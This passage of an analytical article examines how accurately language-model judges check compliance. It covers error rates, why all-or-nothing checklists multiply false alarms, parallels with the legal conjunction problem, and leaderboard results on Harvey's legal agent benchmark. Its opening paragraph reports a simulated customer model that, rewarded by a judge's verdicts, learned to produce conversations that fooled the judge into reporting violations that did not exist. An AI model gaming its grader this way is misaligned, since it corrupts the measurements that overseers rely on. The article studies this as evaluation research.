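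These errors also affected the training. The simulated customer earned a reward for each violation it provoked, and the judge's verdicts counted towards that reward. Under one training method, the number of confirmation violations reported by the judge rose from 133 to 302, but a check in ordinary code confirmed none of them. The customer had apparently learned to produce conversations that fooled the judge. When Mishra and colleagues rescored everything with code, the share of rules that their best customers could get the assistant to break fell only from 60% to 55%, because a rule counted as broken after a single violation anywhere in the test. A measure based on the number of violations would have fallen much more.

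### Small models and legal checklists

Dussert tested four models small enough to run on a laptop, because some organisations cannot send confidential data to an outside provider. The test set had 49 chatbot exchanges on five subjects, including privacy, transparency and human oversight, with four yes-or-no questions about each exchange. Average agreement with the labels over three runs, with the questions in different orders, ranged from 51.5% for Mistral 7B to 69.1% for Phi-4 mini. Agreement on a single subject in a single run ranged from 28% to 83%.

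Changing the order of the questions could have a large effect. Phi-4 mini's agreement on privacy fell from 77.5% to 52.5% when Dussert shuffled them. Mistral's scores were identical in all three orders on every subject, but this doesn't establish that its judgments were stable, because a judge that gave the same answers whatever it read would also produce identical scores.

Dussert does not report the two error rates separately, but the models tended to answer "compliant" by default, which leads to false passes. Sometimes a model correctly described a violation in its written reason but still gave the verdict "compliant". The evidence is thin, because no outside experts have validated the labels yet and Dussert puts the margin of error on a single subject at 15 points or more, and probably closer to 30. The test is enough to show that these small models need checking before anyone relies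 on them, but not to rank them.

In *Simplifying software compliance*, Sovrano, Hine and colleagues (2025) had lawyers provide the labels. They turned the AI Act's documentation requirements into 65 yes-or-no questions and prepared documentation for two AI systems, one that approves credit and one that predicts medical spending. They compared the answers of three legal experts with those of a tool called DoXpert. For each question, DoXpert finds the most relevant paragraphs in a document and has GPT-4 answer from those paragraphs alone.

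DoXpert agreed with the majority of the experts on 84.6% of the questions about the medical system and 96.9% of those about the credit system. The researchers report that a judge that always answered "yes" would have scored nearly as high, at 81.5% and 93.9%. Their figures imply that, across both systems, the experts found 16 requirements unmet and 114 met. DoXpert passed 11 of the 16 unmet requirements (a false-pass rate of 69%) and failed one of the 114 met ones (a false-alarm rate of about 1%). Because only 16 requirements were unmet, the underlying false-pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 86%.

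The main reason for so many false passes may be how the researchers prepared the documents. Before the lawyers saw the drafts, the researchers used DoXpert to find gaps, filled them and ran the tool again, so most of the remaining gaps were ones DoXpert could not detect. On the original drafts, its false-pass rate against the researchers' own labels was much lower, at 28% (19 of 67), and its false-alarm rate was 6% (4 of 63). This comparison is rough because different people produced the two sets of labels. Still, any company that revises its documents until a judge passes them should expect a higher false-pass rate than the one measured on unrevised documents.

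Some of the 11 false passes may also be open to dispute. The three experts all agreed on only 78% of the questions about the credit system and 68% of those about the medical one, and kappa between pairs of experts ranged from 0.15 to 0.46.

### What explains the spread?

The table gives the error rates, most of them calculated from the counts above. For Sovrano and colleagues, it uses the original drafts and adds the results for GPT-4 without DoXpert's search step.

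| Judge | Material | False-alarm rate | False-pass rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | Accounting disclosures | 95% | At most 4% | About 50% |
| GPT-4 alone | AI Act documentation | 48% | 13% | 69% |
| DoXpert (GPT-4 with search) | AI Act documentation | 6% | 28% | 83% |
| Judge in *PROBE* | Booking conversations | 73% | 10% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Research reports | 5% on average with false passes | 5% on average with false alarms | 95% |
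| GPT-5.4 | Coding records | 11% on average with false passes | 11% on average with false alarms | 89% |

Stronger models do better. When models judged the same research reports in RuVerBench, their balanced accuracy ranged from 51.6% to 94.7%. AIReg-Bench found a similarly wide range on a single set of documents. But size alone is a poor guide to accuracy. Qwen3.5-9B scored 88.1% on RuVerBench's research reports, while Llama 3.1 8B, an older model of about the same size, scored 51.6%. In Dussert's test, Phi-4 mini beat Mistral 7B, which has about twice as many parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model).

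How a judge is set up can matter as much as the model it uses. DoXpert and the "GPT-4 alone" judge used the same version of GPT-4 on the same drafts. Without DoXpert's search step, GPT-4 read the documentation in large chunks and scored each from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted the answer as "yes" if any chunk scored 3 or more. This setup produced eight times as many false alarms as DoXpert and half as many false passes. Someone who saw only one of these results could easily conclude that GPT-4 was inherently too strict or too lenient.

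Small changes to the instructions can also have large effects, especially on weaker models. Berger and colleagues included a worked example in some of their prompts. Changing the example's answer from "yes" to "no" cut GPT-3.5's overall score on the IFRS requirements from 70.0 to 35.2, but GPT-4's only from 70.1 to 67.7. Peng and colleagues also conclude that weaker models are more sensitive to the prompt, but their own results are mixed. On coding records, telling the judge to be strict raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points but lowered the score of Kimi K2.6, the strongest of the six models in that experiment, by 9.2.

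Long evidence makes the task harder, at least for some models. The coding records in RuVerBench are about seven times as long as the research reports, and 17 of the 18 models scored lower on them. GPT-5.4 lost only two points, while Qwen3.5-27B lost almost 16. Length is probably not the only reason, because the coding records also contain many failed attempts and later repairs, and a judge has to work out which actions count. Length also can't explain the false alarms in *PROBE*, where conversations lasted at most eight turns.

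The effect of a rule's wording is harder to assess, because the tests with the most accurate results left out the most awkward rules. Peng and colleagues removed requirements that depended on subjective preferences or missing information, or that combined several independent conditions. This makes the labels more reliable, but an inspector cannot drop a legal duty because it is vague. Sovrano and colleagues kept their questions close to the wording of the AI Act, and their experts often disagreed.

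Judges can also make mistakes when the rules are clear. The two people who labelled the booking conversations agreed on all but one instance, so the rules were clear to them, although they had written the study and knew the rules unusually well. The judge did worst on a rule that applied only in certain circumstances. Many legal duties are conditional in this way. For example, a company must notify customers if it loses their data, or keep extra records if it uses a certain kind of system. A test of a judge on such duties needs plenty of cases in which the condition is not met, because a judge that ignores the condition will look accurate if every case meets it.

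## Why does an all-or-nothing verdict multiply small errors?

Suppose a retailer has met every requirement, and a judge checks them one at a time. On each check, the judge has a small probability a of raising a false alarm, so it gives the right answer with probability 1 − a. Suppose also that its errors are independent, meaning that a mistake on one check makes a mistake on another neither more nor less likely. The judge then gets two checks right with probability (1 − a) × (1 − a), and all k checks right with probability:

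(1 − a)^k

Under the all-or-nothing rule, a fully compliant retailer passes only if the judge gets every check right, so the probability that the judge makes no errors is also the share of fully compliant cases that pass.

| False-alarm rate per check | 5 checks | 10 checks | 20 checks | 57 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95.1% | 90.4% | 81.8% | 56.4% |
| 2% | 90.4% | 81.7% | 66.8% | 31.6% |
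| 5% | 77.4% | 59.9% | 35.8% | 5.4% |

The last column is not an extreme case, since Sovrano and colleagues needed 65 questions to cover the AI Act's documentation requirements. With a list of 57 requirements, a judge that correctly passes 99% of met requirements still fails more than 40% of compliant companies.

When the number of checks times the false-alarm rate (k × a) is small, it is a good estimate of the share of compliant cases that fail. With ten checks at a 1% false-alarm rate, 9.6% of compliant cases fail, slightly less than 10% because a few get more than one false alarm. Half fail once the list reaches 69 checks at a 1% rate, 35 at 2% or 14 at 5%.

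Real checks differ in difficulty, so the exact calculation multiplies together the separate pass rates of all the checks. Nine checks with a false-alarm rate of 1% and a tenth with 30% together pass 64% of compliant cases, only slightly more than ten checks at 5% each. An inspector can tell these two situations apart by counting the false alarms for each check, but not from the overall pass rate. Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rubrics Carry the Standard* that when the errors are spread evenly across the checks, no single check looks wrong on inspection.

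They also tested the multiplication on reports by an AI agent that looked for security problems in simulated cloud systems. For 12 versions of the checklists, multiplying the pass rates of the individual checks predicted the share of correct reports that passed to within 2 points. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the checks' errors are independent, because each simulated system had only three correct reports. If one check failed all three, the predicted and actual pass rates would both be zero, however the other errors were related.

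### The single hidden violation

Now suppose that the retailer has broken m of the k requirements. It passes only if the judge misses all m violations, each with probability b, and raises no false alarm on the rest:

b^m × (1 − a)^(k − m)

Suppose a case has ten checks and a and b are both 5%, so the judge is equally accurate on met and unmet requirements. About 60% of compliant cases pass and 40% fail. A case with one violation passes with probability 0.05 × 0.95^9, or 3.2%, and a case with two passes 0.2% of the time. The combined verdict is therefore wrong about 13 times as often for a compliant case as for a case with one violation.

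A single false alarm fails a compliant company, so each extra check raises the risk of a false fail. The judge passes a non-compliant company only if it misses every violation, so extra violations make a false pass less likely.

The 3.2% pass rate is low partly by luck. The judge misses the single violation 5% of the time, but in 37% of those cases it raises a false alarm about something else, so the company fails anyway. The overall verdict is then correct, but the company is told to fix something that already complies, and the real violation remains. If the judge never raised false alarms, 5% of companies with one violation would pass.

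A longer list makes this kind of luck more common. With 57 checks at the same error rates, only 0.3% of companies with one violation pass, but only 5.4% of compliant companies do. The balanced accuracy of the combined verdict is therefore about 53%, compared with 95% for each check.

The asymmetry also depends on b being small. Many judges miss violations much more often than they raise false alarms. With ten checks, a false-alarm rate of 1% and a false-pass rate of 30%, the results are:

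| Violations in the case | Share of cases that pass |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90.4% |
| 1 | 27.4% |
| 2 | 8.3% |
| 3 | 2.5% |

A retailer that has neglected its duties in general will almost certainly fail, but one that has met nine requirements and broken the tenth passes more than a quarter of the time. Only one check can detect that violation, and the other nine can fail the retailer only by mistake. A company that has revised its documents until a judge passes them is likely to resemble the second retailer.

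### When errors come together

Errors are rarely independent. If the mailing record is missing from the retailer's file, a judge may wrongly find that the retailer failed both the written notice and the deadline requirements. If the judge misreads the definition of "customer", it may get every requirement that mentions customers wrong. When false alarms cluster in the same cases, fewer compliant companies fail than if the same number were spread across more cases, because a second false alarm doesn't change the verdict on a case that has already failed.

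It is possible to put limits on the effect without knowing how the errors are related. The chance of at least one false alarm can't be lower than a, the chance of a false alarm on any one check. It also can't be higher than k × a, because adding up the separate chances counts a case with two false alarms twice. The share of compliant cases that pass therefore lies between:

max(0, 1 − ka) and 1 − a

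For ten checks at 5%, the limits are 50% and 95%, and independence gives 60%. For ten checks at 1%, they are 90% and 99%, and independence gives 90.4%. So when k × a is small, assuming independence is close to assuming the worst case, and the result can be much better if errors cluster.

The upper limit applies when all the false alarms fall in the same cases. For example, 5% of files might lack a document that every check depends on, while the judge makes no mistakes on the others. In a probably more realistic example, 4% of compliant files are so incomplete that the judge marks every check as failed, and the remaining files have independent false alarms at a rate of just over 1% per check. Each check still has an overall false-alarm rate of 5%, but 86% of compliant cases pass instead of 60%.

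The lower limit applies when no case has more than one false alarm. A judge might come close to this if its instructions encouraged it to find exactly one fault in each document. Errors with unrelated causes are roughly independent and give a result between the two limits. For example, a judge might mistake a date on one check and read "adequate" too strictly on another.

In Asgari and colleagues' results on RAGTruth, a collection of model-written answers that people have labelled for unsupported statements, failed checks cluster substantially in the same answers. The judge twice applied ten general checks to 40 answers that the annotators considered faithful to their sources. In each run, 21 or 22 answers failed the check against conclusions that go beyond the source, 15 to 17 failed the check against merging passages, and 11 to 14 failed the check against unsupported answers. If these failures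 were independent, only about 19% of the answers would pass all three checks, and fewer would pass all ten, but 33.8% passed all ten. The highest possible figure is about 46%, the pass rate of the strictest check.

The likely cause is that the three checks fail answers for similar reasons. Answering a question from several passages usually takes light synthesis, which the annotators accepted but the checks rejected. An answer that combined two passages could easily fail more than one check.

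Clustering has the opposite effect on false passes. If b is 5%, a judge with independent errors misses both of two violations 0.25% of the time. If it misses them for the same reason, such as believing a false statement that both requirements depend on, it could miss both up to 5% of the time. The formula b^m can therefore greatly understate the chance that a company with several violations passes. Checking the same violation by different methods can keep the misses closer to independent. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), a rule-based checker detected 71% of the faults that researchers had inserted into medical agents' work, and a majority vote of language models detected 87%. Together they detected 97%, close to the 96% expected if their misses were independent.

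### Other ways to combine the verdicts

Some rules need only one condition to be met. Suppose a law excuses a retailer from notifying customers if any one of ten exemptions applies. False passes now accumulate instead of false fails, because one mistaken pass is enough to excuse the retailer. A retailer that qualifies for none of the exemptions is wrongly excused with probability 1 − (1 − b)^k, which is 40% for ten exemptions and a false-pass rate of 5%. A retailer that qualifies for exactly one is wrongly refused with probability a × (1 − b)^(k − 1), or 3.2%.

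Repeated submission can have the same effect. In the example with ten checks and 5% error rates, a company with one violation has a 3.2% chance of passing on each attempt. If the judge's errors are independent each time, a company that keeps submitting reworded documents has a 47% chance of passing within 20 attempts. The true figure could be lower, because the judge may miss or catch the same violation every time, but the company would have good reason to look for wording that changes the verdict.

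A more lenient rule passes a case with at most one reported failure. With independent errors, a compliant case then passes with probability:

(1 − a)^k + k × a × (1 − a)^(k − 1)

The first term covers cases with no false alarms and the second covers cases with exactly one. For ten checks with both error rates at 5%, the results are:

| Violations in the case | Pass if all checks must pass | Pass if at most one fails |
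|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.9% | 91.4% |
| 1 | 3.2% | 64.5% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 6.5% |

Allowing one failure passes most of the compliant companies that would otherwise fail, but it also passes almost two-thirds of companies with one violation. Most of those pass even though the judge correctly reported the violation, because the rule ignores one failure whether or not it is real. The allowance also helps less as the list grows. With 57 checks and a 5% false-positive rate on each, only 21% of compliant cases pass.

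Asgari and colleagues found that, on one set of model-written checklists for the security reports, allowing one failure raised the share of correct reports that passed from 5.6% to 69.4%. Three rounds of rewording the checks had left that share unchanged. Allowing one failure may be a good trade-off when grading reports, but in compliance checking it amounts to changing the law, unless the regulator permits one breach or someone investigates the failure before excusing it.

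### The same problem in court

Lawyers have argued about a version of this problem since the 1970s. In an American civil case, the plaintiff must usually show that a claim is more likely true than not, which the standard account treats as a probability above 50%. Suppose a negligence claim has three elements (breach of duty, causation and damages) and the evidence makes each 60% likely. Each element meets the standard, but if they are independent, the probability that all three are true is 0.6^3, or 21.6%. As Schwartz and Sober (2017) explain in *The Conjunction Problem and the Logic of Jury Findings*, the plaintiff then either wins with a claim that is probably false or loses after proving every element to the required standard.

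These probabilities are different from the judge's error rates. A false-alarm rate is the chance of a wrong verdict given the truth, while the 60% is the chance that something is true given the evidence. But both multiply in the same way. If an inspector is 90% sure that each of ten requirements is met, and the doubts are independent, the inspector should be only 35% sure that all ten are met.

Ten verdicts of "met" would not show those doubts. *Jury Voting Paradoxes* describes a similar loss of information when juries turn their degrees of belief into yes-or-no findings for a judge to apply. An inspector who was 99% sure of each requirement would return the same ten verdicts as one who was 60% sure, but the chance of full compliance would be 90% for the first and less than 1% for the second.

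*Aggregation and Law* (Porat and Posner, 2012) discusses the reverse case, which is closer to a regulator's position. A plaintiff brings two independent claims, each with a 40% chance of being valid. The chance that at least one is valid is 64%, but the plaintiff loses both because courts generally consider each claim separately. Similarly, a regulator that alleged ten independent violations, each 10% likely, would fail to prove any of them, although there was a 65% chance that the company had committed at least one.

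Courts do combine probabilities within a single element. If a parked car rolls downhill, the driver may have failed to set the brakes, turn the wheels towards the kerb or put the car in gear. A jury can find the driver at fault without deciding which of these happened. The legal result therefore depends partly on how the law divides a claim into elements, just as a compliance result depends on how someone splits the rule.

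One proposed solution to the conjunction problem, from the legal scholar Kevin Clermont, is to replace multiplication with a rule from fuzzy logic, under which a combined claim is as strong as its weakest element. If fault is 60% certain and causation is 70% certain, the claim is 60% certain. Schwartz and Sober object that this treats every element except the weakest as fully proved. In ordinary probability, the whole claim is at most as likely as its weakest element, and it is that likely only if the other elements are certain to be true whenever the weakest one is. There is no reason to assume this holds in general for compliance checks.

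In *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof*, Cheng (2013) proposes dropping the 50% threshold and comparing the plaintiff's story with each of the defendant's possible stories. Suppose a plaintiff has to prove that a driver was speeding and that the crash caused a neck injury. If each claim is 60% likely and the two are independent, the plaintiff's full story has a probability of 36%. The alternatives are speeding without causation (24%), causation without speeding (24%) and neither (16%). The plaintiff's story is more likely than each of these, so the plaintiff wins.

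One objection is that the defendant needs only one element to be false, and the chance of that is 64%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* attributes a version of this objection to the philosopher Rafal Urbaniak. Cheng's answer is that a trial asks the jury to settle on an account of what happened, so the defendant cannot add up the probabilities of every way the plaintiff might be wrong. That may suit a dispute between two parties, but it would be a poor way to certify compliance. If a company is 90% likely to meet each of ten requirements, full compliance is at least nine times as likely as any other exact combination, but an inspector needs to know the chance that the company has broken at least one rule, which is 65%.

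Others measure how strongly the evidence supports a claim instead of how probable the claim is. The statistician Philip Dawid argues that several independent testimonies together can give more support than any one of them. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Urbaniak has shown that the combined support for two elements can also be lower than the support for either alone. Opponents of probability thresholds, and some defenders, prefer to assess the whole story against all the evidence. This avoids multiplying separate estimates, but someone still has to check that the story contains every element the law requires.

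*Conjunction and Aggregation* (Levmore, 2001) suggests that requiring a large majority of jurors to agree may partly take the place of multiplying probabilities, because their agreement may deserve more confidence than any of them reports individually. This argument would apply to a panel of AI judges only if they made sufficiently different mistakes, so asking one model the same question twelve times is a poor substitute for asking twelve jurors.

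Schwartz and Sober have a simpler answer, which builds on work by the legal scholar Dale Nance. They say a plaintiff should have to prove each element, and the jury should also have to find the whole claim more likely true than not. This removes the paradox but raises the standard for the individual elements. For the combined probability to exceed 50%, four equally likely, independent elements must each be more than 84% likely, ten more than 93% and a hundred more than 99%.

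Schwartz and Sober's survey of model jury instructions found that most American jurisdictions leave room for this reading. Only 11 of 47 jurisdictions clearly reproduced the problem in their civil instructions, and 15 of 45 did so in their criminal instructions. One of them was the District of Columbia, which tells jurors in negligence cases that they must find for a plaintiff who proves each element. Software that declares a company compliant whenever every check passes follows the same logic. Under their approach, passing ten checks would show only that the company had not yet failed, and someone would still have to ask how likely it was that all ten results were right.

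They also argue that the gap is usually smaller than the multiplication suggests, because the elements of a claim tend to support each other. For example, proof that a driver breached a duty of care is also proof that the driver had one. If fault is 95% likely given causation, the whole claim passes 50% when causation is just over 52.6% likely.

The legal scholar Richard Friedman points out that dividing a claim into more elements does not change its probability if the substance stays the same. A negligence claim does not become harder to prove when a court lists four elements instead of two. But a judge can make an error on each element, so dividing a question can still make a compliant company more likely to fail. Someone might split one question with a 5% false-alarm rate into five narrower questions with independent errors. If the rate on each falls to 1%, about 95% of compliant companies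 still pass. If it stays at 5%, only 77% do.

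## How large is the effect in real evaluations?

In real evaluations, work that meets almost every requirement often fails under the all-or-nothing rule, but false alarms by the judge are only one cause. The checklist may include items that aren't required, or the work may really be faulty. Asgari and colleagues at Microsoft separated these causes in a controlled experiment. Harvey, which sells AI software to lawyers, applies the all-or-nothing rule to much longer checklists, where the causes are harder to tell apart.

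### Security reports with planted flaws

Asgari and colleagues invented 12 cloud computing systems, each with an inventory of its settings. In one of them, anyone on the internet could read the company's payroll files, and the system kept no log of who did. The researchers prepared six short security reports on each system. Two were correct, and the other four each had one flaw: one missed a problem, one invented a problem, one put a real problem in the wrong place and one exaggerated what an attacker could do. Because the researchers had planted the flaws, they didn't need experts to tell them which reports should pass.

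A judge compared each report with the inventory and answered a list of yes-or-no checks under the all-or-nothing rule. The researchers wrote six checks for each system, and the judge passed 95.8% of the correct reports using these lists. Claude Opus, a language model, wrote twelve checks for each system from the same inventories, and the judge passed only 4.2% of the correct reports using those. The judge rejected every flawed report with both sets of lists.

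Changing the judge made little difference. Three Claude models passed 95.8% to 100% of correct reports with the hand-written lists and 0% to 4.2% with the generated ones. When the generated checks were presented in other ways, such as scoring each from 1 to 5, at most 8.3% of correct reports passed. Even with just the four checks that Opus had ranked as most important, only 20.8% passed.

Nearly every generated check that failed a correct report required something outside the task, such as advice on how to fix the problem. The judge correctly answered "no" because the report contained no such advice, so a more accurate judge would not have helped. Similarly, if the checklist for the data-loss rule included "does the notice apologise?", compliant retailers that didn't apologise would fail even if the judge never misread a notice. Pass rates multiply in the same way whether a check fails good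 work because the judge misread it or because the check requires too much.

Correct reports often failed because of a single bad check. The generated lists that did much better when one failure was allowed had about eight checks per system, and the researchers tested them on a larger set of 108 reports. Of the 36 correct reports in that set, 23 had failed exactly one check. But allowing one failure would make a good checklist miss many flawed reports. For the system with the exposed payroll files, the published answers show that the hand-written list caught five of six flawed reports, four of them through a single check. With one failure allowed, it would have caught only one.

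The hand-written lists also had an advantage because the people who wrote them knew which flaws to expect. The larger set included 12 reports that left out a real problem nobody had planned for, and the hand-written lists caught none of them.

### Longer checklists on human-labelled texts

The researchers repeated part of the experiment on two public datasets with human labels, SummEdits and RAGTruth. In SummEdits, people marked summaries of conversations and meetings as consistent or inconsistent with the original. RAGTruth is the collection of model-written answers and summaries described above. For each dataset, Opus wrote ten general checks in order of importance. The table compares judges that used checklists of different lengths with a judge that gave its verdict without one.

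| Checks | SummEdits: consistent texts passed | SummEdits: inconsistent texts caught | RAGTruth: faithful texts passed | RAGTruth: unfaithful texts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1% | 76.0% | 80.6% | 88.1% |
| 3 | 86.3% | 77.4% | 77.5% | 92.5% |
| 6 | 79.5% | 80.8% | 55.6% | 96.2% |
| 10 | 76.7% | 83.6% | 41.2% | 95.0% |

On RAGTruth, balanced accuracy was 84% without a checklist, 85% with three checks and 68% with ten. Adding the last seven checks caused another 36% of the faithful texts to fail but caught only another 2.5% of the unfaithful ones. On SummEdits, balanced accuracy fell less, from 84% without a checklist to 80% with ten checks, probably because those checks rarely required anything that a consistent summary lacked.

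When the judge read the ten RAGTruth checks as one paragraph and gave a single verdict, it passed 75.0% of the faithful texts instead of 41.2%. The requirements were the same, so Asgari and colleagues attribute the difference to how the answers combine. A judge that reads everything together can overlook one doubtful inference in an otherwise faithful text.

### How a useless checklist scores 89%

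People who build test sets for judges often start with good material and plant flaws in it, so most of the cases end up flawed. Accuracy on such a set can be very misleading. The generated lists that passed 5.6% of correct reports caught 98.6% of flawed ones. If 90% of a test set is flawed, their accuracy is:

0.9 × 98.6% + 0.1 × 5.6% = 89.3%

The lists that fail almost every report have a balanced accuracy of 52%, about the same as a coin toss. The hand-written lists passed 97.2% of correct reports in the larger set and caught 83.3% of flawed ones. On the same test set, where 90% of reports are flawed, those rates give an accuracy of only 84.7%, so choosing by accuracy would favor the lists that fail almost everything.

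### Which check is to blame?

If many compliant companies fail an inspection, the inspector will want to know which checks are responsible. Several checks may fail the same company, so counting each check's failures is not enough. Asgari and colleagues divide each failed case equally among the n checks that failed it, giving each a share of 1/n.

This is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among those who contributed to it. If the checks are added one at a time in random order, the case passes until the first check it fails is added. Each of the n failing checks is equally likely to be that first one, so each changes the verdict in 1/n of the orders and gets a share of 1/n. A check that the case passed never changes the verdict, so its share is zero. Shapley values are usually slow to compute, but here a single pass through the judge's answers is enough.

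A check's score rises with the share of real violations it catches and falls with the share of compliant cases it fails. The example below adapts one from the study to the data-loss rule.

| Company | Expert label | Checks that failed it | Share for each of those checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Violation | Written notice | 1 (credit) |
| 2 | Violation | Written notice, deadline | 1/2 (credit) |
| 3 | Violation | Deadline, kinds of data, advice | 1/3 (credit) |
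| 4 | Compliant | Advice | 1 (blame) |
| 5 | Compliant | None | None |

The written-notice check has a credit of 1.5 and is the only one that caught company 1, so removing it would let a violation through. The advice check has a credit of one third and a blame of 1. Without it, company 4 would pass, and the other checks would still catch company 3.

That would be a good reason to delete a check from a list for grading reports, but an inspector still has to check the duty to give adequate advice. The inspector could write a clearer question or have a person review every failure on it. Low credit can also be misleading, because a check earns none if no test case contains the violation it looks for, however important the check is.

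In the set of 108 reports, the 72 hand-written checks produced 60 cases of credit and one of blame. The 92 generated checks produced 34 cases of blame, out of only 36 correct reports.

### What happens when a model reviews the checklist

Asgari and colleagues had three Claude models review checklists for gaps and ambiguities over four rounds, and the checklists mostly got worse. Under Opus, the share of correct reports that passed the hand-written lists fell from 97.2% to 5.6% in one run and 11.1% in another. It fell to 5.6% under Haiku, a smaller model, and to 63.9% under Sonnet. The new checks mainly demanded advice on fixing the problems, the same demand that had already ruined the generated lists.

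Review could also make a list too lenient. The researchers had improved the generated lists by showing Opus the correct verdicts for 36 reports. This raised the share of correct reports that passed from 5.6% to just over 80%. The improved lists included a broad check for whether the report mentioned every other real weakness in the inventory. This check caught all 12 unplanned omissions. When Opus reviewed the improved lists without the correct verdicts, it deleted the check for nearly every system, calling it vague in one of its notes. The lists then caught only 25% of the unplanned omissions in one run and 8.3% in the other. Sonnet kept the check but turned it into a list of items it expected, with a similar result.

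Judges generally handle broad questions badly, but here a broad question was the only one that caught problems the checklist's author had not foreseen. An inspector who removes every broad question may therefore miss some violations.

Across all the reviews, the models deleted 186 checks. Of these, 78 had caught a flawed report that no other check caught, and only two had contributed to failing correct reports. Letting the model write its own test cases did not reveal the problem, because the model wrote them to the same mistaken standard as the checks. The judge agreed with the model's intended verdicts on at least 71 of 72 test reports in every round, while the checklist kept failing 94% of the correct reports.

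In the security experiment, review did no harm when the models could only delete or merge checks. Another effective safeguard was to lock the checks that came from people or labelled examples and reject new checks that failed correct reports. With it, nine of ten series of revisions stayed within 5 percentage points of their starting quality.

The judges and reviewers were all Claude models, so models from other companies might add or delete different things. Each comparison of security checklists used only 24 to 36 correct reports, so differences of a few points could be chance, but a fall from 97% to 6% could not.

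### Harvey's benchmark for legal work

Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark tests whether AI agents can do the work of a junior lawyer. It is one of the largest public uses of the all-or-nothing rule, though it does not test compliance. An agent gets a short instruction and a folder of documents and has to produce a finished piece of work, such as a memo (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026, *Open-Sourcing Harvey’s Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark*). The first release had 1,250 tasks and more than 75,000 pass-or-fail criteria, an average of a little over 60 per task.

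In one task, a client plans to buy a software company for $458 million. The agent has to find the contracts that would change or end if the company had a new owner. The files contain nine hidden legal issues, each with four to nine criteria, for a total of 57. The criteria cover the facts, how serious the problem is, how much money is at stake and what the client should do.

Grupen and colleagues defend the all-or-nothing rule by arguing that a report that identifies eight of ten risks is not 80% useful, because the missing ones could change the terms of the deal or surface after it closes. In their first results, published in *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, passing 7.1% of tasks.

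Two other companies, Vals AI and Artificial Analysis, run the benchmark on 120 private tasks from Harvey. Google's Gemini 4 Argon leads the November 19, 2026 leaderboard in Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026). It met 96.3% of the criteria and completed 27.1% of the tasks. Artificial Analysis published its first results in July in *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) and has since replaced them with a new version, *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*. The last column of the table shows the share of tasks that would pass if each had 62 criteria and failures on those criteria were independent.

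| Leaderboard | Leading model | Criteria met | Tasks passed | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis, July | Claude Fable 5 | 93.6% | 14.2% | 1.7% |
| Artificial Analysis, v1.1 | Astra for Law 6.2 | 94.4% | 20.8% | 2.8% |
| Vals AI, November | Gemini 4 Argon | 96.3% | 27.1% | 9.7% |

The all-or-nothing rule clearly has a large effect, but a much smaller one than independence predicts. The prediction depends somewhat on the exact number of criteria. Harvey reports an average of 50 criteria, with hundreds in the largest tasks, for tasks of the same kind that it uses to train its own model. With 50 criteria, the prediction for Gemini 4 Argon would be 15%, still far below 27.1%.

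### Why more tasks pass than independence predicts

Like a judge's errors, an agent's failures tend to cluster. An agent that overlooks a contract will probably also get the facts, the money at stake and the recommendation wrong, so it fails several criteria but only one task. Suppose a task has nine issues, and an agent meets either all or none of the criteria for each issue. If it misses 3.7% of issues, it completes 0.963^9, or 71%, of tasks. Real agents must sometimes get an issue partly right, so their completion rates fall between 9.7% and 71%.

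Differences in task length also raise the expected pass rate. Suppose half of the tasks have 20 criteria and half have 104, which keeps the average at 62. If each criterion fails independently 3.7% of the time, 47% of the short tasks and 2% of the long ones would pass, or about 25% overall. That is almost the observed figure, without assuming that failures cluster within tasks.

Vals AI gives both rates side by side for eight of the leading models. For each, it is possible to work out how many independent criteria per task would produce the observed result:

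number of criteria = log(share of tasks passed) / log(share of criteria met)

This gives 35 for Gemini 4 Argon and between 30 and 37 for all eight models. If the figure is also about 35 for better models, a model would have to meet 98% of the criteria to complete half of the tasks. The pattern probably comes mainly from the tasks, since it is so similar for models from different companies.

### Failures by the model and errors by the judge

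A failed criterion on these leaderboards may mean that the agent did poor work, the judge made a mistake or the criterion was impossible to meet. Before the November leaderboard, Harvey removed 17 unsolvable criteria from the private tasks. That is about 0.2% of the criteria, if the private tasks have about as many criteria each as the public ones. But if each unsolvable criterion was in a different task, 17 of the 120 tasks, or 14%, had been impossible to complete.

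Vals AI also found that its judges could not see tracked changes in Word documents. Some criteria concern text that an agent inserted or deleted in a contract, so the judges had been deciding them without the necessary evidence. Vals AI fixed the fault, and a later update also made comments visible.

The choice of judge can also affect the results. Vals AI uses two judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and averages the share of tasks each passes. Gemini 4 Argon's 27.1% is therefore 65 passing verdicts out of 240. Both judges may have passed the same 32 tasks and one of them a 33rd, or they may have passed far fewer tasks in common.

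In July, Artificial Analysis used a single judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro. It now averages the verdicts of GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5. It also gives no credit for work that contains a serious false statement about the source documents, even if the work meets every criterion. It warns that the old and new scores are not comparable, so the rise from 14.2% to 20.8% does not measure how much the agents improved.

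The added check explains some of the differences between the two companies' results. Meta's Muse Wonder Full completed 23.3% of tasks on Vals AI's leaderboard and 13.1% on the one from Artificial Analysis, where it averaged 0.62 serious false statements per task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 0.06 there, and its scores were closer, at 16.3% on Vals AI's leaderboard and 15.0% on Artificial Analysis's. Vals AI and Artificial Analysis also run the agents with different software, so it is impossible to say how much of the difference comes from the judges.

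The high scores on individual criteria do limit the false-alarm rate. The judges failed 3.7% of Gemini 4 Argon's criteria, so unless they did worse than chance, their false-alarm rate on its work was at most 3.7%. A rate that high could still explain almost any result. The leaderboard would look the same if all of the agent's work had been perfect and every failure had been a false alarm.

Comparing models is somewhat more informative. The same two judges passed 27.1% of tasks by the leader, Gemini 4 Argon, and 1.7% of those by the lowest-ranked model. If the judges were about equally strict with both, most of that gap must come from differences in the agents' work. The leader's shortfall from 100% could still be due to either its own work or the judges' strictness.

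### A test with attorneys

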